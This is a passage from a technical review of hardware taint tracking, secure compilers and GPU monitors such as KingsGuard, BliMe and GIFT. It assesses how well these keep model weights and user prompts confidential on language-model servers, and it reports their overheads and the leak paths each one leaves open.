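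The design lets the contents of registers and memory carry a tag that marks them as secret. It treats the rest of the machine's state as visible to the attacker, including which instruction comes next, which addresses the program uses and how long an instruction takes. The processor raises a fault whenever tagged data would affect something visible. This also closes timing channels that KingsGuard leaves to other defences.

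The greedy decoder would fault at its first comparison because the branch depends on tagged scores. ElAtali and colleagues rewrite a very similar example, a loop that finds the largest number in an array, to remove the branch. Their matrix multiplication code needs no changes, which is encouraging for language models because matrix multiplication takes up most of their running time.

Other parts of a model server would be harder to adapt. A decoder normally stops when it produces an end-of-answer token, but checking for that token is a branch on a secret. On *BliMe*, the server would have to generate the same number of tokens for every request, or choose the number from public information. To look up a generated token in a table, it would also have to read the whole table and pick out the right entry by arithmetic, because it couldn't use the token as an address.

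*BliMe* has no approved paths for releasing results. Its encryption unit always encrypts tagged data with the key of the client whose tag the data carries, and removes the tag in the same step. A hijacked program can choose what to send but not who can read it. If an attacker changes the address or length in the release routine, the client receives different data of their own, which nobody else can decrypt. The software may still return a wrong answer, since the guarantee covers only confidentiality.

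KingsGuard restricts where in a program data can be released, and BliMe restricts who can read the result, but neither limits how much a release reveals to its recipient.

**The proof.** ElAtali and colleagues proved the main property in F*, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. They call two states of the machine equivalent if an attacker could not tell them apart. Equivalent states have the same next instruction, the same addresses in the cache, the same tags and the same untagged values, and differ only in the values of tagged data. If *P* is one step of the processor, the property is:

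s₁ ≡ s₂ ⟹ P(s₁) ≡ P(s₂)

If each step turns equivalent states into equivalent states, so does any sequence of steps. The result therefore holds for every program, including malicious ones, and covers both explicit and implicit flows.

The theorem is about a model processor with eight instructions: load, store, branch if zero, add, subtract, multiply, AND and XOR. The model is more precise than a simple taint rule in some cases. For example, it treats a secret multiplied by a public zero as public, because the result reveals nothing about the secret.

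Each instruction in the formal model takes one cycle, so the proof doesn't cover instructions that take varying amounts of time. It also doesn't cover speculation, in which a processor executes instructions before determining whether the program needs them. ElAtali and colleagues added protections for both to a realistic processor design, but considered a formal model of that design a major project in its own right. They did not build the security chip because similar ones already exist.

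*BliMe* reports tests of the processor on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure to act as a new hardware design. The processor used about 4% more of the chip's resources with one-bit tags and 9% more with eight-bit tags. Power consumption rose by less than 1.5%. Standard benchmark programs took 23% longer on average with either tag size.

Much of this slowdown came from the development kit, which fetched far more tag data than the processor needed. In a simulation, fixing this reduced the slowdown from 25% to 8%. These figures measure the effect of the extra memory traffic for tags. They exclude any slowdown from rewriting a program to avoid branches on secrets, which could be much larger for some programs.

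Some existing code already avoids such branches. ElAtali and colleagues successfully ran a stream cipher from a cryptographic library with a tagged key. Other cryptographic code would need changes. A program on *BliMe* cannot stop when a decrypted message is forged, because the decision to stop would depend on secret data. It has to continue and include a warning in the encrypted result.

### Checking the program before it runs

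A compiler can catch some of these leaks without new hardware. It uses a type system, a set of rules that gives each variable a label and rejects any program in which secret data could reach a public output without a marked declassification. Because the compiler can examine both sides of a branch, it would catch the mistake in the greedy decoder. The decoder changes `index` inside a branch that depends on secret scores, so `index` needs a secret label, and the programmer has to declassify it before sending it.

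In *Type-Directed, Secure-by-Construction Enclave Partitioning for LLVM*, Nuzzo, Dodson and colleagues (2026) present a type system for LLVM, an intermediate language into which compilers translate C, C++ and Rust. Their tool uses the type system's labels to split a program into a part that runs inside an enclave and a part that runs outside. To limit label creep, it finds the point where the two sides of a branch meet again and drops the branch's label there. A public counter that the decoder updates after its loop could therefore stay public.

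The tool can handle large programs. Nuzzo and colleagues used it on OpenSSL, a cryptographic library with about 426,000 LLVM instructions, and it labelled only 0.16% of them secret. Developers had to mark at most one secret by hand for each level of confidentiality, and the tool inferred the other labels in under ten minutes.

Noninterference has been proved for programs that never declassify anything, even against an attacker who can read all memory outside the enclave. For programs that do declassify, the proven property is a weaker one, gradual release. If two runs have declassified the same values so far, everything else an attacker can observe is also the same. A model server with this property would leak nothing beyond its declassified answers, but the property does not limit what those answers reveal.

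DFLATE, a language by Gollamudi and colleagues, extends such guarantees to programs spread over several machines. Its guarantee for secrecy is stronger than its guarantee for integrity, the property that an attacker cannot influence trusted results. The machine that hosts an enclave carries all the enclave's messages, and no type system can stop it from withholding them.

In *Language Support for Secure Software Development with Enclaves*, Oak, Ahmadian and colleagues consider a host that manipulates an enclave's inputs to get secrets released. In one example, the enclave may reveal a secret only after a certain year, but the host supplies the date and can get the secret early by giving a false one. Their extension of Java, called JE, rejects this program because untrusted input influences the decision to release the secret. They prove a property called robustness, which means that a host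 that interferes learns no more than one that only watches.

KingsGuard has no equivalent rule. Its taints record which data is secret but not which data an attacker may have influenced. If the developer in this example approved the path that reveals the secret, a false date would make the program take that path, and the hash would match.

JE also covers a host that repeats or reorders its calls to the enclave. KingsGuard restarts its hash at each exit, so it cannot check the order of separate calls. This would be a problem for a language model that computes an answer in one call and sends it in a later one, if another call sets the current user's key. A hostile host could have the enclave compute an answer for one user, switch to a second user's key, and then request the answer. Each call would follow a legitimate path, but the second user could read the first user's answer.

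For this kind of host, JE treats any variable that one call writes and another reads as untrusted. It would not declassify the stored answer until the developer explicitly marked it as trustworthy. This would draw the developer's attention to the mistake but wouldn't fix it.

Each theorem depends on assumptions that a real system might not meet:

| Work | What the theorem guarantees | Main assumptions |
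|---|---|---|
| Nuzzo and colleagues | Noninterference, or gradual release if the program declassifies data | The program passes the type check, pointers never cross between secret and public memory, and leaks through whether a program finishes do not count |
| Gollamudi and colleagues | Noninterference across several machines | The program passes the type check and never declassifies the secret in question |
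| Oak and colleagues | Robustness against a hostile host | The enclave platform is trustworthy and there are no timing or other side channels. If the host can reorder calls, the original program must use every function that declassifies data in every run |

Gaps also remain between the theorems and the tools. The LLVM tool does not enforce the rule about pointers, and it is permissive about some kinds of instruction that the theory leaves out. Nuzzo and colleagues have not proved that splitting a program preserves its behaviour, although their tests suggest that it does. The JE tool is more cautious than its formal model, because it allows declassification only in the statement that returns a result.

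None of the three theorems covers an attacker who diverts a program by overwriting a function's return address. After that, the machine is no longer running the program that the compiler checked. Hardware tracking is most useful in this situation, so it could complement a type system. The type system could catch mistakes such as the decoder's, and the hardware could keep checking after a hijack if the gap in its load rule were closed.

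### Whose secret an answer carries

KingsGuard's single taint bit does not distinguish the owner's weights from the user's prompt, so the hardware cannot enforce rules such as "only this user may receive the answer" or "the prompt may go back to the user, but the weights may not". The developer has to build those distinctions into the approved paths, and a data-only attack can undo them.

*BliMe*'s tags identify an owner, but its processor would fault as soon as the program multiplied the weights by numbers computed from the prompt. ElAtali and colleagues explain that the result would have no clear owner.

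A model server on *BliMe* could avoid the fault by leaving the weights untagged. Everything computed from the prompt would then belong to the user and be returned encrypted under the user's key. This would protect the prompt but not the weights. It fits the setting ElAtali and colleagues designed the system for, where a server may combine a client's secrets with its own data. The server could instead give the weights and the prompt the same tag. The multiplications would work, but the encryption unit could then encrypt the weights for the user, just as it does the answer.

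DFLATE's labels can express joint ownership, much as Denning's lattice can, and reading a jointly owned result requires the authority of both parties. If these labels were applied to a model, releasing an answer would need permission from the model's owner and the user, while releasing the raw weights would need only the owner's. Shi and colleagues also distinguish owners to some extent, by giving a model's parameters their own label.

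Putting joint labels into hardware would take more memory. An eight-bit tag could use one bit to show whether a value depends on the weights and the other seven to identify one of 127 users, with zero meaning no user. Two users' prompts still couldn't be mixed, but either could be combined with the weights. With one such tag for every eight bytes, 400 gigabytes of weights would need 50 gigabytes of tags, compared with 6.25 gigabytes for KingsGuard's single-bit tags.

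## Tests of the KingsGuard prototype

Allaqband and colleagues tested KingsGuard on a small processor, using programs written for embedded devices, and measured low overhead. However, they describe running only two attacks. For the others, they give only arguments that the design would stop them.

The KingsGuard prototype was built into a Shakti-C core, a processor that uses the open RISC-V instruction set, and run on an FPGA board, the Xilinx Arty A7-100T. The core processes instructions in five stages and in program order, whereas server processors usually reorder instructions to avoid waiting for memory. It has a 16 KB instruction cache and a 16 KB data cache. KingsGuard was also added to gem5, which simulates a processor cycle by cycle.

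The speed tests used Embench and MiBench, two collections of small programs typical of embedded systems. The programs ran entirely inside the enclave. The MiBench runs probably took place in the simulator, because they used a second level of cache that the FPGA core, as described, does not have.

### Costs in hardware and speed

| Part of the design | Extra logic (lookup tables) | Extra one-bit registers | Average slowdown, Embench | Average slowdown, MiBench |
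|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 985 | 837 | 0.46% | about 5% |
| Taint tracking | 1,812 | 293 | 2.33% | 2.8% |
| Declassification | 2,356 | 4,491 | 0.09% | 0.5% |
| Total | 5,153 (10.8%) | 5,621 (12.9%) | about 2.9% | about 8.3% |

Lookup tables here are the small configurable blocks that make up an FPGA's logic. Allaqband and colleagues report an overall average slowdown of 5.69%, close to the midpoint between the two suites' slowdowns.

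The engine that computes the control-flow hash accounts for about 40% of the extra logic and nearly 70% of the extra registers. The additions raised the processor's power consumption by 0.9% and did not lower its maximum clock speed. The software changes were also small, at 90 lines in the Linux kernel and 341 in the security monitor.

The hardware count probably understates what a larger machine would need. The 837 one-bit registers added for isolation could hold only 13 entries of the ownership table, enough to cover 52 KB of memory, so the prototype must either keep most of the table in other storage on the chip or cover very little memory. Either way, the 10.8% figure doesn't include a table big enough for a server.

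Memory-heavy programs slow down the most because the processor reads or writes a taint with every load or store. It does this whether or not the data is secret, so marking more data as secret should not slow a program further. That would help a language model, in which nearly everything is tainted.

Taints and data share the same caches, which hold memory in 64-byte lines. One line of taints covers 64 lines of data (4,096 bytes), so a program that reads memory in order needs a new line of taints only once every 64 lines. A program that jumps around in memory may need a new one for almost every read, and each one can push useful data out of the cache.

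The measurements fit this explanation. In Embench, mont64 had the highest taint-tracking overhead, and it accesses memory much more often than the other programs. In MiBench, the overhead of a hashing program fell from 6.1% to 2.3% as the caches grew. The overhead of a checksum program fell at first but then rose again, because the unprotected version had started to benefit from the extra cache, so more performance was lost when taints took up part of it.

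The overhead of isolation depends mainly on how often a program enters and leaves the enclave. It might be small for a model server that did a lot of arithmetic between exits.

The very low overhead of declassification is harder to explain. A 256-bit SHA-2 hash takes 64 rounds, and compact hardware often does one round per clock cycle. At that speed, the engine could not keep up with a program that branches every ten instructions. Either the engine is faster, or the hardware skips most branches, for example by ignoring repeats inside a loop. Allaqband and colleagues do not say which. If the hardware does skip branches, the hash would miss changes inside loops.

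To show that KingsGuard can work alongside defences against timing attacks, Allaqband and colleagues added SassCache, an existing cache design that randomises where data is stored. This makes it very hard for an attacker to find addresses that reliably push out the victim's data. Adding SassCache caused an average slowdown of 1.93%. They measured only the slowdown and did not report trying a timing attack on the combined system.

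### Two planted leaks

The most realistic test used a program that monitors power transformers for partial discharge, a small electrical breakdown in the insulation. Sensors send encrypted readings to a central system, where the enclave decrypts them, analyses their frequencies and encrypts the results before releasing them. KingsGuard slowed this program by 5.55%, of which isolation accounted for 3.1 percentage points, taint tracking for 2.25 and declassification for 0.2.

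In the first attack, Allaqband and colleagues planted a memory bug in the analysis code and exploited it in gem5 to try to copy decrypted readings out of the enclave. The hardware blocked the store because the readings were tainted and the current hash did not match the approved path.

For the second test, the researchers added a processor register that ordinary programs can read, and changed the analysis code to write decrypted readings into it. Without protection, a program outside the enclave could read the value after the enclave stopped running. KingsGuard prevented this because the register carried the enclave's identity number.

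These tests show that two of the main checks work in a complete application, but not how KingsGuard would fare against an attacker who knows its rules and tries to get around them. Neither test involved changing the length or address of an approved release, or using a table lookup to remove a taint, though the published rules appear to allow both. The application also had only one approved path, along its encryption routine, so the tests give little idea of how the scheme would work in a program with many.

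In a much broader security analysis, Allaqband and colleagues list 12 published attacks and flaws and conclude that KingsGuard prevents them all. The original attacks target Intel, Qualcomm, NVIDIA and Apple hardware, so they would not run unchanged on a RISC-V core. The analysis instead gives a short sequence of instructions for each of four ways data could leave the enclave and explains which check would stop the leak.

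| Way out of the enclave | Published cases | Leak tested on KingsGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a secret to outside memory | 9 | The planted memory bug, but no time-of-check or exception-handling attack |
| Encoding a secret in an outside address | 1 (SGXDump) | None |
| Leaving a secret in a shared register | 1 (M1racles, on Apple's M1 chip) | The register added for the test |
| Sending a secret through a shared device | 1 (a flaw in Qualcomm firmware) | None |

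The argument about addresses is fairly convincing because the rule on tainted outside addresses has no exceptions, but the argument about time-of-check attacks is weaker because some of these attacks don't change the program's path.

### Comparison with earlier defences

Allaqband and colleagues compare KingsGuard with six earlier systems that protect enclaves while programs run. Two, ReZone and LightEnclave, use hardware to divide protected software into compartments, so that a bug in one does not expose the others. An attacker who takes over a compartment holding a secret can still send that secret out, whereas KingsGuard checks the data as it leaves.

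The other four work in software. Allaqband and colleagues say that such approaches can add more than 200% overhead, but the overhead varies greatly with the system and the program.

One of their sources for this figure is *GuaranTEE* (Morbitzer, Kopf and Zieris, 2022), in which a program in one enclave reports every step of its path to a second enclave, which checks them against a map of valid steps. On a set of calculation-heavy benchmarks, the average overhead was 225 times the original running time, not 225 percent. But on a service that signs health certificates, the time per request rose only from 54.8 to 57.3 microseconds, or about 5%. The checking took another 28 microseconds per request on a second processor thread.

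KingsGuard has two advantages over *GuaranTEE*. It can block a leak before the data leaves, while *GuaranTEE* records a violation for the owner to find later. It also hashes the whole route a program takes. Suppose a program has two valid routes, A–B–C and D–B–E, and an attacker forces it along A–B–E. *GuaranTEE* would miss the attack because each step is valid on its own, but KingsGuard would compute a hash that matches neither valid route. However, the developer has to list the valid routes for KingsGuard, and it needs a new chip, while *GuaranTEE* runs on existing Intel processors.

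SgxMonitor, described in *Designing a Provenance Analysis for SGX Enclaves* (Toffalini, Payer and colleagues, 2022), also tracks the enclave's state. According to Allaqband and colleagues, this lets it detect time-of-check attacks that follow the expected path. Its median overhead was 3.9 times on small tests, but the PostgreSQL database ran only 1.6 times slower.

The remaining two systems, *HasTEE+* (Sarkar and Russo, 2024) and Deluminator, track information flow, as KingsGuard does. HasTEE+ is a Haskell library, and its flow checks added about 2 milliseconds to each query in a password checker. Sarkar and Russo note that Deluminator reports violations but does not prevent them. Allaqband and colleagues write that information-flow systems of this kind can stop direct copying but not leaks through addresses, shared registers or devices.

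These figures come from different machines and programs, so they cannot be ranked reliably. The comparison also leaves out earlier processors with hardware taint tracking, including BliMe and Raft. Raft, a RISC-V design by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), slowed two small benchmarks by less than 0.1% and a larger set of standard programs by 0.13%. Its results make KingsGuard's low taint-tracking overhead plausible and suggest that a different design might reduce it further.

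### An estimate for a large model

Nobody has measured KingsGuard's overhead on a language model. The following figures are estimates based on its published design, for a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each (2 terabytes in total).

One taint bit for every 64 bits would add about 31 GB, or 1.6%, which seems acceptable. The effect on speed is less certain, because the processor has to read the taints along with the weights.

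If the model uses all its weights to produce each token and the hardware can read 20 terabytes per second, reading the weights once takes 100 milliseconds. If the processor reads them in order and uses each line of taints fully before discarding it, the taints add 31 GB of traffic, or about 1.6 milliseconds. In the worst case, it has to fetch a new 64-byte line of taints for every 64-byte line of weights, which doubles the traffic and raises the reading time to 200 milliseconds. Matrix multiplication usually reads weights in large, regular blocks, so the added time would probably be much closer to 1.6 milliseconds than to 100. Models that use only some of their weights for each token would read proportionally fewer taints.

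Large models normally run on graphics processors, where this estimate is less reliable. A graphics processor hides memory delays by keeping thousands of threads active, so that some calculate while others wait. This does not add memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model generates text. In tests for *GPUArmor* (2025), a design that catches memory errors on graphics processors, an existing tagging scheme slowed programs by 20% because fetching tags used extra bandwidth. That scheme stores an 8-bit tag for every 16 bytes, four times as many bits as KingsGuard, but the slowdown was still well above the roughly 6% of memory that the tags occupied. If KingsGuard's taints behaved similarly, they would slow programs by several percent instead of 1.6%.

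*Implicit Memory Tagging*, a paper by NVIDIA researchers, describes a way to avoid this traffic. It builds the tag into the error-correcting code that memory already stores, so checking the tag needs no extra storage or memory access. However, the published method checks whether a tag matches an expected value, while a taint tracker needs to determine the tag's value.

Writing results could be a bigger problem than reading weights. The taints for 512 neighbouring words share one 64-byte line, so many threads storing results side by side would have to update the same line. The hardware would have to combine these updates without losing any, which is much easier on a small core that runs one instruction at a time.

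KingsGuard's rules are also written for instructions with one or two inputs. Graphics processors have units that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one instruction, which would need a new taint rule. The simplest rule would taint the entire result if any input were tainted. This would suit a model whose weights are all secret, but it would taint many harmless results in other programs.

The control-flow hash would be even harder to adapt to a graphics processor. KingsGuard keeps one hash for one sequence of jumps, but a graphics processor's threads can take different branches and finish in varying order. A single shared hash could change from run to run even when every thread ran correctly. Separate hashes would avoid this, but the hardware would need many hashing engines or a way to share a few. One engine adds more than 4% to the logic of the small RISC-V core.

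Tracking taints in software on the graphics processor would require no new hardware. However, Shi and colleagues cite a roughly threefold slowdown for programs that track every instruction, so they track whole segments of memory instead.

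## Prototypes that track data while a model answers requests

Other researchers have built systems that track secret data while a neural network answers requests, though Allaqband and colleagues did not run a neural network on KingsGuard. A 2019 system kept both the model and the user's input secret, but the model was a small image classifier on an ordinary processor. More recent systems handle large language models on graphics processors, and mainly prevent one user's data from reaching another user.

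### A classifier with one way out

*CONFLLVM*, the compiler that treats all of an enclave's data as private, appeared at the EuroSys conference in 2019. It divides a program into a large untrusted part, which includes the code that parses input and does the main calculation, and a small trusted part, which handles encryption and communication. Only the trusted part may release private data. The programmer marks private data in function and global variable definitions, and the compiler determines which other variables can hold it.

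The untrusted code gets two separate regions of memory, one public and one private. A variable's address therefore shows whether the variable is private, and the program needs no taint bits. The trusted code has a third region, which the untrusted code cannot access.

The compiler catches some leaks before the program runs. For example, it reports an error if the code passes a password to a function that writes a public log. Other leaks depend on what happens at run time, so the compiler also inserts checks on memory accesses. Each check confirms only that an address is in the expected region, so a faulty copy that runs past the end of a public buffer can still read other public data, but not a password in the private region.

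An attacker who hijacks the program might try to jump past these checks. KingsGuard would detect the unusual route from its hash. *CONFLLVM* instead puts a 64-bit marker in front of every function. Fifty-nine of the bits form a random pattern that appears nowhere else in the program. The other five record whether each of the function's four argument registers and its return register is meant to hold private data. Before calling a function whose address it calculated at run time, the program compares the marker at that address with the labels of the data it is about to pass. It makes a similar check when a function returns. An attacker can still send the program down a wrong route, but only one on which private data keeps its label. This restricts the attacker less than KingsGuard does, but the developer does not have to list any paths.

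A separate 1,500-line program checks that the compiled binary contains all these protections, so nobody has to trust the compiler's five million lines. The researchers proved that code that passes this check satisfies noninterference, provided that the trusted functions do not leak. The proof does not cover side channels or information revealed by whether the program finishes.

The classifier ran in an Intel SGX enclave, using a version of the Torch machine-learning library and an eleven-layer network. The untrusted part had about 36,000 lines of code and handled only private data, including the weights, the user's image and all intermediate results. This avoids the problem that KingsGuard's published rules have with a greedy decoder. A loop that searches for the most likely class has to store that class's position in private memory, because the untrusted code has no public memory to write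 to.

Only one trusted routine can release private data. It sends the chosen class, one of ten, to a web server outside the enclave, so the cloud operator can apparently read the result but not the image or the weights.

Over 10,000 requests, classifying an image took 26.87% longer on average than in the same enclave without the compiler's protections. The true overhead is probably lower, because the researchers had to compile two of the 13 source files without optimisation to avoid a bug. The program spent almost 70% of its time in a tight loop of arithmetic, where the processor could check addresses and calculate at the same time. A language model on an ordinary processor also spends most of its time in such loops, so its overhead might be similar.

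The release rule restricts the form of an answer, but not how the untrusted code arrives at it. An attacker who took over Torch could choose each class to encode a small piece of the weights, and the trusted routine would report it as usual. A choice among ten classes carries at most about 3.3 bits, so stealing a model this way would be very slow. A language model's release routine would have to let through whole paragraphs, so each answer could leak much more.

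The experiment also provides little evidence of how well the classifier would resist an attack. The compiler stopped all three vulnerabilities that the researchers planted to test it, but those were in a web server, a file compression tool and a short test function.

*CONFLLVM* also has only two levels of secrecy, so it cannot keep Alice's private data separate from Bob's. This mattered little for a classifier that processed one image at a time. But language model servers process many users' requests together, and a bug could put Alice's data into Bob's answer without moving anything out of the private region.

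### Why tracking every instruction is slow on a graphics processor

Large models also need graphics processors, where a taint tracker on the main processor helps little. Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* that the main processor cannot monitor a program on the graphics processor after launching it.

*GPU Taint Tracking* (Hayes, Li and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first tracker to work on the graphics processor itself. The tracker adds instructions to each GPU kernel, a program that runs on the graphics processor and typically does one job, such as a matrix multiplication. These instructions update the taints as the data changes.

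These extra instructions are slow. To find the taint of a value in memory, a thread must first calculate a 64-bit address with 32-bit arithmetic, which takes several steps. It may then wait hundreds of cycles for the taint to arrive. The graphics processor can run other threads in the meantime, but it cannot run a thread's instructions out of order.

Hayes and colleagues made taint tracking faster by having the tracker skip instructions that could not affect its result. In many kernels, most instructions only use thread numbers and array sizes, which are not secret, to compute which part of the data each thread should process. An analysis before the program runs finds the values that could both come from a secret and reach memory, and the tracker follows only those. It also keeps register taints in spare registers, which by itself reduced the slowdown by 78% on average.

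Together, these changes made tracking 5 to 20 times faster on a set of programs that included three kernels from Caffe, an early deep-learning library. Shi and colleagues reported a remaining slowdown of 2.5 to 5.7 times. With that slowdown, a service that now runs on 1,000 graphics processors would need 2,500 to 5,700.

Hayes and colleagues designed the tracker mainly to erase secrets that programs leave in GPU memory and to detect malware that hides there. The tracker checks every copy out of GPU memory. If a copy includes tainted data, the tracker either raises an alert or marks the destination as tainted too. It has no approved path for releasing tainted data.

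### GIFT and the separation of users

GIFT, which Shi and colleagues published in August 2026, avoids most of this overhead by working out in advance how each GPU kernel moves data. It is meant to stop a language model server from giving one user's data to another.

A server such as vLLM groups requests into batches. It stores each conversation's intermediate results in blocks of GPU memory, known as the KV cache, and a table records which blocks belong to which request. Shi and colleagues used a known flaw in an older version of vLLM to run their own code in the server. They replaced the function that looks up a request's blocks with one that always returned the first request's blocks. When two test users then sent greetings giving their names as Alice and Bob, both received a reply addressed to Alice.

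The graphics processor ran only genuine kernels during this attack, and Bob's answer left the server in the normal way. KingsGuard would probably have missed the attack in the hypothetical layout where a short, separate routine sends the answers, because the routine's hash would have matched and a single taint bit could not have shown that Bob's answer contained Alice's data.

**Encrypted scheduling.** GIFT takes advantage of the fact that the serving program on the main processor mostly schedules work and moves data around, and rarely needs to read that data. A small trusted program called the GIFT monitor controls the graphics processor, and the serving program handles only encrypted tokens. A request goes through these steps:

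1. At start-up, the monitor loads the weights into GPU memory, labels them as parameters and registers the GPU kernels that the model needs. It will not run any others.
2. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with a key that only the user and the monitor have.
3. The serving program groups the encrypted tokens into a batch and tells the monitor who owns each one. If it names the wrong user, decryption fails.
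4. The monitor decrypts the tokens, puts them in GPU memory and records the owner of each segment.
5. Before each kernel runs, the monitor checks which data the kernel will combine. It refuses to launch a kernel that would mix two users' data, and otherwise records who owns the results.
6. When results leave the graphics processor, the monitor encrypts them with their owner's key.

In the attack on vLLM, the monitor would have refused to combine Alice's stored blocks with Bob's request.

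Each token gets a random number before encryption so that repeated words look different. The exception is the end of an answer, which the monitor marks with a special code so that the serving program knows when to stop. The serving program therefore learns each answer's length, which BliMe's rules would not allow.

**Rules for whole kernels.** Consider a kernel that adds a vector of weights to every row of a matrix and then replaces negative results with zero. Each row belongs to one user. Suppose there are 32 users and 5,120 numbers in each row. According to Shi and colleagues, a conventional tracker would have to follow seven instructions for each number:

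7 × 32 × 5,120 = 1,146,880 operations.

GIFT checks once that the vector is labelled as a parameter. Then it reads the owner of each input row and records the same owner for the output row:

2 × 32 + 1 = 65 operations.

To write such a rule, a developer draws a graph of which inputs can affect which outputs. KLEE, a tool that explores the possible paths through a program, then checks that the kernel has no other flows. KLEE cannot analyse GPU code, so the developer must first translate the kernel into C++, partly with scripts, and a mistake in the translation could hide a flow. If the kernel's source is not available, the developer can only estimate the rule by trying different inputs, which could also miss flows.

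The finished library covers 29 families of kernels, enough for common models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. One of Shi and colleagues' example kernels finds the position of the largest number in each row, as a greedy decoder does. The rule gives this position the same owner as the row. The chosen token therefore keeps its label, although it would lose its taint under KingsGuard's published rules, which apply to one instruction at a time.

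The monitor applies the rules on the main processor while the graphics processor runs earlier kernels, so the checks cause little delay. It also has to prevent conflicts between kernels that run at the same time. For example, a background transfer could overwrite Alice's stored results with Bob's while another kernel was reading them. The monitor records which kernels last read and wrote each segment and blocks launches that could conflict.

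GIFT has two versions. In the basic version, the monitor runs in its own virtual machine, and users have to trust the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. GIFT-CC removes the need for this trust by putting the monitor in an enclave and using a graphics processor with enclave features. Users can check the setup by attestation before sending any data.

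Shi and colleagues tested both versions with vLLM and with DistServe, a serving system that separates the processing of prompts from the generation of answers. The largest reductions in throughput were:

| Version and graphics processor | Compared with | DistServe | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT, NVIDIA A800 | Unmodified server | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| GIFT-CC, NVIDIA H100 | Unmodified server without an enclave | 6.7% | 3.2% |
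| GIFT-CC, NVIDIA H100 | Unmodified server in an enclave | 2.4% | 1.7% |

The reduction reached 10.7% with speculative decoding, in which a faster method proposes several tokens and the main model checks them. Most of the reduction came from encrypted transfers between the main processor and the graphics processor. Compared with a server already in an enclave, GIFT-CC caused a reduction of at most 2.1%.

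The ownership records took up less than 130 MB, while KingsGuard's taints for a model with 72 billion two-byte weights would take up 2.25 GB. GIFT ran models of up to 72 billion weights on eight graphics processors, but the researchers had only one H100 for GIFT-CC, so they left out the largest models.

The monitor has only 5,600 lines of code and offers the serving program 32 operations. However, GIFT-CC's security also relies on a reduced Linux kernel of about a million lines, NVIDIA's driver of 1.4 million lines and a supporting NVIDIA library of unknown size. It does not rely on vLLM and its dependencies, which total 3.6 million lines. Neither version protects against side channels, denial of service or tampering that makes the model's answers wrong.

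GIFT also works only if the serving program never needs to read the data. A company that screens prompts for misuse on the main processor, for example, would have to move that check into the monitor or onto the graphics processor.

GIFT labels the model's weights so that the monitor can confirm that a kernel is using them where it should, and not another user's data. It does not aim to protect the weights themselves. Shi and colleagues do not say what the monitor does if the serving program asks for a copy of the weights. It could refuse, since no user owns them.

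Under the published rules, anything a kernel calculates from the weights and a user's data belongs to the user, which could let a user extract some of the weights. A typical language model first looks up each token in a table of weights and copies out the matching row. A hijacked serving program could run this step alone and request the result. The monitor would treat the row as the user's data and encrypt it for the user. A user working with the intruder could send every token in the vocabulary and collect the whole table.

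Matrix multiplication might expose other weights in the same way. Multiplying (0, 1, 0) by a matrix with three rows gives the matrix's second row. These attacks are deductions from the published rules, and Shi and colleagues did not test them. Their monitor may also restrict outgoing data in ways they do not describe.

### Tags inside an accelerator

Some machines run neural networks on accelerators, circuits built for a particular kind of calculation. These can defeat taint tracking. *PAGURUS* (Piccolboni, Di Guglielmo and Carloni, 2018) gives the example of a program that converts a secret photograph to greyscale. A taint-tracking processor would mark the new image as secret, but an ordinary accelerator returns it unmarked, so it can leak.

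PAGURUS fixes this by putting a circuit called a shell around the unmodified accelerator. A trusted driver sets which tag the shell checks for in the input and which tag it adds to the output. The tags sit at even intervals in the data, starting from a random position. An attacker who overwrites the input will probably overwrite a tag too, and the shell stops the accelerator when it reads the wrong tag.

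The accelerator may already have produced some output by then. Piccolboni and colleagues call the share of the output that gets through "information leakage", although it does not measure how much anyone learns about a secret. This share was lowest for matrix multiplication, because that accelerator has to read most of its input before it can write much output.

The shell uses about 1,600 lookup tables, less than a third of the number KingsGuard adds to its processor. It protects against attackers who exploit bugs in an application, but assumes the hardware and driver are trustworthy. The published version gives the whole output a single tag, so it could not separate two users' data in the same batch.

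Tags for individual rows make such batches possible. ElAtali, Jekel and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Oblivious ML Accelerators using Hardware Security Extensions*, describe Dolma, which adds them to an open-source matrix accelerator called Gemmini and connects it to a BliMe processor. Gemmini calculates

C = A × B + D.

In a neural network, each row of A can hold a different user's data, while B holds the weights and D holds numbers to add to the result. A tag of zero means a row is not secret. Each row of C takes its tag from the corresponding rows of A and D and from all the rows of B. If those rows have two different non-zero tags, the accelerator stops with a fault.

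Suppose the first row of A belongs to user 1, the second belongs to user 2, and B and D are untagged. The first row of C then gets tag 1 and the second gets tag 2. The two users share a batch, and each result can leave only after it is encrypted with the right user's key. But if the weights had a different tag, say 3, both rows would cause a fault. In ElAtali and colleagues' example, the user's image is secret and the model is not.

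Tracking rows adds little overhead because Gemmini always performs the same steps. Each row takes a fixed number of cycles to pass through the array of multipliers, so its tag can wait in a queue and rejoin the row at the end. Gemmini also has fixed circuits for simple operations such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Ordinary software often does this with a branch, which would cause a fault on BliMe if the number were secret.

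ElAtali and colleagues tested Dolma on an FPGA with ResNet-50, an image classifier. Dolma was 5.6% slower on average than unmodified Gemmini, mostly because it had to fetch tags from memory. The largest version, with a 32 by 32 array, was 4.4% slower and used 16.7% more of the chip's resources and 16.5% more power.

The researchers also extended BliMe's computer-checked proof to cover a simplified accelerator that multiplies and adds matrices. Their threat model is the strictest among these designs. They assume the attacker controls all the software on the server, including the operating system, and can measure how long operations take. They exclude only attacks that need intrusive physical access.

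Other accelerators would be harder to protect. Some save time by skipping multiplications by zero, so their speed reveals something about the data. A graphics processor runs programs with branches and memory addresses that can depend on secrets. ElAtali and colleagues doubt that the same row-by-row method could work on a graphics processor, and leave the problem for future work.

### Checking the path of a GPU program

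GIFT relies on each registered kernel doing what its rule describes, but an attacker might change what a kernel does while it is running. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published attack in which a value supplied by the attacker makes a kernel write past the end of an array. This overwrites a return address, and the kernel jumps to the wrong function.

WarpGuard (July 2026) checks the path a program takes as it runs partly on the main processor and partly on the graphics processor. It extends the kind of remote checking that C-FLAT introduced. NVIDIA's graphics processors run threads in groups of 32, called warps. The threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction together, so one thread can record the path for all of them. If a branch divides the warp, the hardware runs the two sides in turn, and one thread on each side keeps a record. A separate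 verifier program then checks that every recorded step is possible in the original code.

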